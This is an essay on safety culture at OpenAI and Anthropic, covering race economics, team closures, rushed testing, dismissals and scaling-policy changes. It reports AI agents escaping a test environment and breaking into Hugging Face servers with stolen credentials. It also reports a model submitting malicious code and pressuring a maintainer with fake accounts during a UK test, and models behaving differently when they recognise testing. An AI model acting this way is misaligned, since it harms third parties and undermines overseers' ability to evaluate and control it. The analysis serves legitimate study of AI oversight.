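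The result depends heavily on what people think of the rival. If they keep their own figure at 0.80 but think the rival's is 0.40, the break-even point falls to about 3.5 points, and the 5-point delay is no longer worth it. If they think the rival is just as careful as they are, they should accept the delay even if it eliminates nearly all their chance of being first. People can therefore fear the technology and still be patient, but fear of competitors pushes them to hurry. Coxon told Axios that at Anthropic there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

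Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how much good the extra time would do. If the delay raised the lab's figure by 0.06 instead of 0.03, it would be worthwhile up to a loss of about 11.5 points, so even the 10-point delay would be justified. A lab therefore has a stronger reason to delay if it knows what it would do with an extra month.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei's case for building AI at a careful company is broader than the argument for arriving first. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic set out to show that a company could be careful and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would start to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

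In the example, a race to the top works by getting the rival to copy the lab's safety practices. If this raises the rival's figure from 0.60 to 0.70, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 0.70 to 0.75 without any delay, which is a bigger gain than the lab could get from the 5-point delay. But the lab probably has to stay near the front for anyone to copy it, and doing so uses up slack.

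The rival may also respond by hurrying. Suppose the lab's refusal to delay leads the rival to skip some tests, and the rival's figure falls from 0.60 to 0.57. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.685, which is lower than the 0.692 the lab would have got by accepting the 10-point delay if the rival had not hurried. The simple argument for arriving first leaves out the empirical question of whether a careful leading company mostly improves its competitors or mostly hurries them.

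According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, Coxon rejects trying to solve alignment at top speed, which he thinks would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He calls entering the final stage of the race a "hubristic gamble" and thinks a private company should not make that decision.

Another weakness is that every company can make the same argument. If two labs each believe that they are at 0.80 and the other is at 0.60, both will see a reason to hurry, though at most one of them can be right. The people making these estimates also stand to become rich if their company wins, which gives them a reason to overrate their own carefulness and the harm from delay. And the estimates are extremely rough. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton, who has himself put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, said anyone giving such probabilities is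 making "a wild guess". The choice in the example depended on the difference between 5 and 10 points, and nobody could honestly claim to know such a figure that precisely.

I would not conclude that the argument for hurrying is always an excuse.

If a rival really is reckless and close behind, a careful company may make everybody less safe by stopping. But people who use this argument should be able to say what evidence would persuade them to slow down, and should be suspicious if its conclusion always matches what their investors want.

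The chance of a good outcome is much better if both companies delay. Neither loses any of its chance of being first, and if each gains 0.03 from the extra safety work, the overall chance of a good outcome rises to 0.73. This result follows from the lab's own estimates, including its low opinion of its rival. It helps explain why frightened people at these companies often ask for everyone to slow down together but rarely propose doing it alone.

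### Has the fear slowed anyone down?

By September 2026 Amodei did want to slow down, and wrote that companies should improve their models' capabilities less quickly so that work on preventing risks had time to keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was that a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

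Both reasons were recent events. Amodei had feared superintelligence since at least 2013, so the fear alone had not been enough to make him call for a slower pace. The fear may still have helped him take the attack seriously. Someone who had never thought about AI systems escaping control could have dismissed it as a minor security problem, since it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

He also explained why he had not supported the 2023 proposals for a pause. At the time he asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he thought studying them for dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

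This is a reasonable argument about slack, because spare time is worth little to people who have nothing useful to do with it. It is less convincing as a complete account of 2023. Even without a dangerous model to study, a company could have used extra time then to train safety staff, set up incident reports or practise stopping a project, much as the Navy's carrier crews spent months practising before a deployment.

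Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others. In that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. In the third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step makes Anthropic's conduct easier to check but doesn't by itself give its engineers more time.

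Both companies paused some training while they investigated what their models had done. But Nolan reports that both were also said to be working on more powerful models, and that OpenAI had begun training one on 28 August. The pauses followed specific incidents, which fits Reason's view that fear affects what people do only if they keep getting data about things going wrong.

More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, also favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. However, it is easier to support a general slowdown than to slow down first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Quartz similarly concluded from an earlier essay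 by Amodei that the prize is too attractive for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey hints that fear and haste can go together. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks) was inevitable were more likely than other researchers to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The published results do not show whether the same people held both views, and most of those who thought it inevitable had other main worries. But a belief that the technology is coming regardless could plausibly produce both attitudes, since it makes the danger seem real and stopping seem pointless.

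## What happened at OpenAI when safety staff lacked computing power, time or a say?

Since 2023, safety staff at OpenAI have complained that they had too few chips for their experiments, too little time to test new models and too little influence over the company's decisions. Many of them feared a catastrophe, so their experience gives some idea of what conviction can do without time, resources or authority. It is an imperfect test, partly because the company may have been short of conviction too, if Coxon is right that many people there had not taken in what was at stake. Much of the evidence also comes from people who resigned or whom OpenAI fired.

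### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped invent the training method that made chatbots useful. OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Salib (2024) points out in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that this was a serious promise from a company whose main expense was computing power.

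The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had "so far". If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. That would still have been many chips for a small team.

The team apparently never got close to 20%, according to people familiar with it who spoke to Fortune in May 2024. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike and Sutskever resigned in the same week that month. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*; Salib). OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it, and said it was integrating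 the team's work into its wider research.

Leike's belief in the danger could not make up for his team's lack of chips. In one of the team's best-known experiments, researchers used a small model, GPT-2, to supervise the training of a much larger one, GPT-4, to test whether a weak supervisor could get good behaviour out of a stronger system. That experiment requires access to a large model and the chips to train it. A worried researcher might choose experiments more carefully, or learn something from smaller models, but would eventually have to try the idea on a large one.

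Leike also lacked authority over the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised his team. Other people decided each week who could use it. OpenAI does not seem to have protected the promised 20% the way the Columbia investigators wanted NASA to protect its technical authority's budget.

### Testing against a launch date

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the month Leike left. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

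The Financial Times reported a similar complaint in April 2025, in an article that the blog Don't Worry About the Vase summarised as describing "the cutting of corners on safety testing". Staff and outside testers said they now had days to examine new models, whereas some testers had been given several months for GPT-4. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

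That answer deserves to be taken seriously, because the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality. Suppose that a new model does something dangerous in one out of every 10,000 test conversations, and that testers can get through 2,000 conversations a day. The chance that they see the behaviour at least once depends on how long they have, and on how they use the time:

| Test | Conversations | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
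|---|---|---|
| Two days | 4,000 | 33% |
| One week | 14,000 | 75% |
| Thirty days | 60,000 | More than 99% |
| Two days, with better-chosen conversations | 4,000 | 55% |
| Two days, with automation that is ten times as fast | 40,000 | 98% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how conviction might replace some time. In the fourth row, the testers are worried enough to think hard about where the model might fail, and their conversations bring out the behaviour twice as often. This improves the result from 33% to 55%, but five more days of ordinary testing would have helped more. Automation helps most, so a company with plenty of computing power can partly make up for a shortage of time.

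However, automated tests mostly catch the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make every row of the table unreliable. Testers also need time to understand any problem they find, and somebody has to fix it. A team that finds something alarming on the second day of a two-day test has no time left to do either unless the company delays the launch.

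In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI shelved a new version of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). So by then a bad result could stop a release, which matters much more than the number of days in the schedule.

### Who had a say?

On paper, OpenAI's board had more authority than any safety team. A nonprofit controlled the company, and most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake in the business. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

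Salib treats this as a defeat for safety, though he grants that it could at first have looked like ordinary corporate politics. Either way, employees and investors would not let the directors use their legal power, so in practice the directors had little authority.

The people in safety jobs had less power than the board. Aleksander Mądry led the team that tested models for catastrophic risks until OpenAI moved him to other work in 2024. One former senior employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power.

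Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described him as a long-serving researcher. One reason he gave for leaving was that there were limits on what he could publish. His team had worked on how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI closed it and moved its members elsewhere.

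Brundage also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, the leaders agreed with the head of their readiness team that no frontier lab was ready, but they still closed the team and went on to build more capable models. This would suggest that shared belief does not reliably lead to shared decisions, although Brundage did say that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when it matters.

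The next cluster of departures came in February 2026, when at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. Tech Brew (2026) noted that their exact reasons varied. OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had set up in 2024 to promote the company's founding purpose to staff and the public.

Two of the OpenAI disputes were about ways of making money from a product, not catastrophic risk, though a reader could easily lump them in with the others. CNN (2026) reported that one researcher resigned over the company's plans for advertising. OpenAI had also fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce pornographic content. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false", and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. These cases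 are relevant here only because people responsible for the product's effects objected to the company's plans and lost.

*Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) reports that ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had also moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI faced stiff competition from Google and Anthropic. Experimental research isn't the same as safety research, but it is one of the places where people have time to pursue ideas with no immediate use, so this shift removes slack even if the safety budget stays the same.

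### The Hugging Face breach and Robinson's resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with stolen credentials in search of information for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

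David Robinson resigned that autumn and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had led the writing of the safety reports for its big launches. He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", and he did not accuse them of being careless or indifferent. But "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", he wrote, it was not achieving the level of care he thought necessary.

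Robinson's colleagues sound a lot like Tucker and Edmondson's nurses. He was well placed to observe a great many launches, but this is one person's judgement, and he may have praised his colleagues' intentions partly out of politeness. People can also be conscientious without fearing a catastrophe, so his essay is better evidence that diligence does not replace time than it is for the same claim about belief in catastrophic risk.

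Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He described this practice, which the company calls iterative deployment, as trial and error. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he accepted that OpenAI had thrived on it, but wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable.

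Trial and error has some merit. A company that releases nothing gets little of the incident data that Reason thought kept organisations wary, and small, early failures may be the least damaging way to learn. But this only works while the company and everyone else can withstand the worst failure it might cause, which is why high-reliability organisations are reluctant to learn this way. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it is the kind of failure a company can learn from. It also happened during testing, before any launch, so delaying the model's release would not have prevented it.

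Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes him calling for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", which is close to an explicit request for slack.

People in other industries know, up to a point, how to build a safety culture. Nuclear engineers run much the same reactor for decades and have long lists of ways it can fail, while OpenAI's engineers work on a new system every few months. Nuclear plants can also lose their good habits, as Medallion did after its budget cut. AI companies could copy the plants' backup systems and slow planning and still lose both in the first hard year, unless somebody outside insists on them.

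A week after the essay appeared, Robinson repeated to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken". The phrase fits his own account poorly. If staff are diligent and launches come too fast, the problem lies mainly with whoever sets the launch dates, and talk of culture can distract from that, as Silbey warned.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving how it monitors models as they run. A spokesperson added that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are sensible, but most of them address the Hugging Face breach and none addresses the complaint about the sprint, though the company had also paused some of its training by then.

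### Three dismissals in October

On 1 October 2026, two days before Robinson's essay came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

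OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The company later described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and praised the three for their contributions to safety.

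The three gave their account in an open letter and separate posts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he replied, "Talking to METR was my job." A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

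OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she told them she no longer needed it and asked them to. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working on commitments by several AI companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning people can still check what a model is doing and why. According to the letter, he had the support of board members and executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three denied leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's newest models being harder to monitor.

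The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have told METR something a rule did not allow. Wang agrees that she opened an email she should not have seen. Companies have good reasons, including safety, to guard information about their most powerful models, and they often decline to discuss why they fired someone. But OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) found no report of an outside review of either side's story. All three had called publicly for a slower pace or raised safety concerns in September. That makes retaliation more plausible, though over a thousand people at AI companies had signed a petition for a slowdown and most of them presumably kept their jobs.

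The three wrote in the letter that the breach and its investigation had no precedent, and that the company's policies "were being developed in real time". Korbak believed that he was acting within them. An organisation with more slack could have taken the time to decide in advance what its staff were allowed to tell an outside investigator after a serious incident. Writing such rules is part of the tedious work of Hudson's calculative stage. Without settled rules, a conscientious employee can break one by accident, a manager who wants to get rid of a critic can easily find one that the critic has broken, and colleagues can't tell which has happened.

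That uncertainty could frighten people even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and act in ways that had been integral to the job a week earlier. Having just been fired, they had an interest in believing this, but it would be odd if nobody had become more cautious. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, interpreted the firings as a sign that there were limits to the dissent OpenAI would tolerate, although star researchers had been winning arguments with its executives about regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had a lot of internal debate and that this was good.

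The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors could see. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. In November it announced that METR and three other organisations would assess it from the inside, within an agreed scope.

### What can departures prove?

Salib argues that when safety researchers leave a company like OpenAI, outsiders should treat it as a warning. Anyone who believed AI might kill everybody would want to work where the most advanced systems were, with talented colleagues and huge resources. Leaving meant giving up perhaps the best chance to help. Salib concludes that Leike and the others would have left only if OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety.

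Salib's argument is good, but its premise is weak, because OpenAI was not the only place where Leike could do his research. He joined Anthropic within two weeks and continued much the same work. He gave up less than Salib supposed, and his departure shows that he expected to do better work at a rival, which is a milder conclusion than Salib's. Some of the conviction that OpenAI lost also ended up at Anthropic.

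Ordinary turnover explains some departures. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, left OpenAI in 2025 after just over a year. The company had grown from 1,000 people to 3,000 in that time, and he was in the top 30% by length of service (Willison, 2025). So at most about 900 of the roughly 1,000 people who were there when he arrived still remained, and at least a tenth had presumably left.

At that rate, a group of 30 people would lose about three a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained after several months of resignations. Even if ordinary turnover were twice the estimate, it would account for only six of those 14 or so departures in a full year. These figures are all approximate, and Kokotajlo had left in April 2024, but only a very large error would make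 the loss look normal.

However, a high rate of departure does not show why people left. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons. People also leave in clusters because a respected boss has gone, a rival is recruiting or their shares have become valuable enough to retire on. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* notes that those who left OpenAI often mentioned changes in its culture and too little investment in safety, but this covers only the people who chose to give reasons.

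Some former staff may have kept quiet because they had signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign them, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI dropped the clause and said it would not take anyone's earned shares. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and severe critic of the company, argued that as of July 2025 it could still stop former employees from selling theirs. Such agreements make the public record more favourable to OpenAI than it should be, at least for the years before 2024. They also make Kokotajlo's warning more credible, because he was willing to give up so much money to be free to speak.

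News coverage biases the record in the opposite direction. Reporters are more likely to interview a researcher who resigns with a letter warning of catastrophe than one who is fairly satisfied and stays. French-Owen's farewell essay was a rare exception. He wrote that safety was "more of a thing" at OpenAI than outsiders might guess, with many people working on it, though he saw more work on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm than on theoretical ones such as AI systems seeking power. That could be a fair division of labour, or the people most worried about catastrophe could have already left.

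Those who stayed might think that the leavers were wrong about the danger, or that they were right but gave up too soon. Or they might be as alarmed as Leike was but need the income. A confidential survey could distinguish between these possibilities, particularly if it included people who had left. For now, the most reliable parts of the record are specific facts that OpenAI does not dispute, such as the closing of a team or the length of a test.

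### OpenAI by Westrum's marks

The public evidence on each of Westrum's six marks is uneven:

| Mark | In OpenAI's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The company asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach | Testers had a week or less before some launches |
| Messengers with bad news | A research leader wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns | OpenAI fired three safety staff without publicly explaining which rules they broke |
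| Responsibility | Members of closed safety teams moved into other teams | The Superalignment team could not get the chips it needed from the rest of the company |
| Links between departments | Balesni had support from executives and board members, by his own side's account | There is hardly any public evidence |
| Failure | OpenAI disclosed the breach and shelved a model that failed its tests | Robinson thinks the company's way of working makes further failures certain |
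| New ideas | OpenAI says it agrees with the dismissed researchers' recommendations | The company moved resources away from experimental research |

OpenAI does best in how it responds to failure. In 2026 it disclosed an embarrassing breach, let outsiders investigate and cancelled a launch. A pathological company would do none of these. OpenAI made the disclosure and allowed the investigation only after something had gone badly wrong, which is typical of the reactive stage, but it cancelled the launch because of a test result, which is better than reactive.

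The closed teams are hard to judge, since the organisations Hudson calls generative also have small safety departments. But those departments are small only because other people have taken up the work. OpenAI's team closed while its leader was complaining that the rest of the company would not give it enough chips, so there is little reason to think that others had taken over its work.

Outsiders cannot settle whether OpenAI fired the three for carelessness with secrets or for being too frank with an auditor. The first reason would make the firings strict but perhaps fair, while the second would mean OpenAI punished messengers, as Westrum's pathological managers do. OpenAI could let an independent investigator see the evidence and publish a short finding without revealing any secrets, so that its remaining staff would at least know what they are allowed to say.

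## Has Anthropic, where the fear is widely shared, built a generative culture?

Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of whether fear of catastrophe can make up for a lack of time and resources. OpenAI's record is hard to interpret because the company may have lacked conviction as well as time. At Anthropic, the fear seems to extend from the safety teams to the chief executive, and the company is in the same race to develop AI.

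Anthropic does better than OpenAI on several of Westrum's marks of a generative culture, mainly because it publishes its own mistakes and lets outsiders look for more. But its staff have tested models in a hurry and overlooked a hole in an important safeguard for eleven months. In February 2026 its leaders gave up their promise to pause.

### Founders, trustees and shareholders

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Business Today (2026) attributes their departure to concerns about commercialisation. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. It was still one when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before selling shares to the public.

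Anthropic also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they can choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. Their job is to represent the public. Like the trainees in the earlier bakery example, the public has little power over the business that is meant to help it.

By the time Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026, the founders had more power than the trust. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left. The trustees also have not used all their power. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, they could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but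 had not done so.

OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal role in something similar, but only if the founders side with them. How they would use that role depends on who works there, which may be changing. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes a company with both effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and employees hoping to profit from the share sale, and says the company is losing allies who helped to build it.

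Some early staff had agreed to give much of that profit away. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026), a former junior employee, says a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares, as all the co-founders had. He wrote this from memory more than three years later. Such a pledge weakens the selfish reason to hurry, but someone who plans to donate the money may still want as much of it as possible.

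### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out capability levels, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

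A rule like this creates slack before anybody needs it. An engineer who thinks the safeguards are inadequate doesn't have to persuade a manager that a delay is worth the money, because the company has already agreed to wait. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, where it should have been on the night before the Challenger launch.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026:

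| Situation | First version, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more capable model | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic has no general duty to pause |
| A safeguard needs help from governments or other companies | Anthropic still needs it in order to continue | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
| Anthropic sets safety goals for the coming months | Safeguards are conditions for going ahead | Goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress |
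| Outsiders want to know the overall risk | No regular risk report | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This follows closely from the argument for hurrying, since a company loses little by delaying when its nearest rival is far behind. But in a close race the leaders will rarely be sure that they are ahead, so the promise may rarely apply.

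Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments, it said, had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND considered the highest standard of security against theft by governments "currently not possible". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, as reported by Firstpost.

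These reasons are better than the headlines suggested. The old policy had done some good, because Anthropic built filters against chemical and biological weapons partly to comply with it. The company had not yet defined most of the later safeguards, and admitting that it could not keep its promise was more honest than defining them loosely and claiming to keep it.

But a promise to pause is only needed when there is pressure to continue. The temptation to go on without adequate safeguards comes mainly from rivals and indifferent governments, so dropping the promise because of them removes it just when it is needed. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans.

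The change could have happened without anyone at Anthropic becoming less afraid, even though it looks like mission drift. Fear of a careless rival is a sincere reason not to stop, so conviction probably helped to justify giving up a source of slack.

Anthropic kept changing the policy afterwards. It lists three more versions by 26 May, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revisions could mean that people are learning, or they could resemble Lawrence Mulloy's six waivers of the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters.

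A good way to tell the difference is to see whether the company moves a threshold well before its models reach it or just as they reach it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

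### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February, two weeks before the new policy. In a letter that he shared with colleagues and then posted on X, he wrote that he had often seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen this in himself and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

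NE Herald's *'World in peril'* notes that Sharma cited no specific incident or decision in his letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and he often referred to poets. *A coincidence that felt consequential*, an opinion piece in The South First (2026), describes the letter as a lament more than an accusation.

This makes the letter much weaker evidence than Jan Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI was short of chips, which outsiders could check by asking how many chips it had. Nothing connects Sharma's departure to the end of the pause promise except the date. The letter does show that a senior safety employee felt constant pressure at the company where that pressure should have been weakest. He included himself among those who had found it hard to resist, which fits the view that conviction gives little protection against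 pressure.

### Testing in a hurry

Developers publish a system card with each important model, describing how they tested it. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, Anthropic wrote that its staff had used the model to debug its own evaluation tools "under time pressure". It acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with the tools people use to measure it.

Anthropic also relied largely on its employees' impressions to judge whether Opus 4.6 could do AI research by itself, because the model was too good for most of the automated tests of that ability. It surveyed 16 employees, and none thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

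Anthropic's February risk report also relied on a survey of this kind. METR (2026), the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

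A survey of 16 people can easily miss a minority view. If a tenth of staff thought the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them nearly one time in five (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.185). The minority might be wrong, but people in a generative culture would want to know why they believed it.

The survey is one of the clearest cases of people using belief and experience in place of spare time and resources. Sixteen worried experts who use a model every day may well notice things that a standard test would miss. But they could not replace the harder tests that nobody had found time to build, and they were judging a product that their colleagues were waiting to release.

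Studies of biological risk have an even worse problem with time. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to measure how much its models could help people with dangerous biology. It admits that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. METR published its summaries of tests on Claude Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, on 9 June and 1 September 2026, twelve weeks apart. At that rate, two newer models would be out by the time a six-month trial produced results.

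Outside testers also had little time. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) used a "minimal set of tasks" to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary. Anthropic's schedule was only part of the problem, since METR had too few hard tasks ready and would have needed time to write more.

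The most worrying example is a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company disclosed the gap, which affected its protection against chemical and biological weapons and which nobody at the company had noticed for eleven months. Few people can be more worried about AI-assisted biological weapons than Anthropic's staff, yet their worry did not lead anyone to find the gap, perhaps because a filter that blocks too little produces no visible fault. Regular checks would probably have found it sooner, but they take staff time however worried the staff are.

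Anthropic's finances do not suggest that it will soon have more time. Mowshowitz calculates from the share-sale documents that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. In his reading, its core business plan is to get AI to improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Such documents have to emphasize what could go wrong for investors, so they may exaggerate the threat from rivals. Even so, commitments about six times as large as its cash give managers a strong reason to keep launching products.

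### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks, giving it internet access and switching off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted.

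The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

In its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It could have blamed the test, since ordinary customers don't get the model with those safeguards off. By Westrum's criterion for how organisations handle failure, asking what caused the behaviour and publishing an unflattering answer is a generative response.

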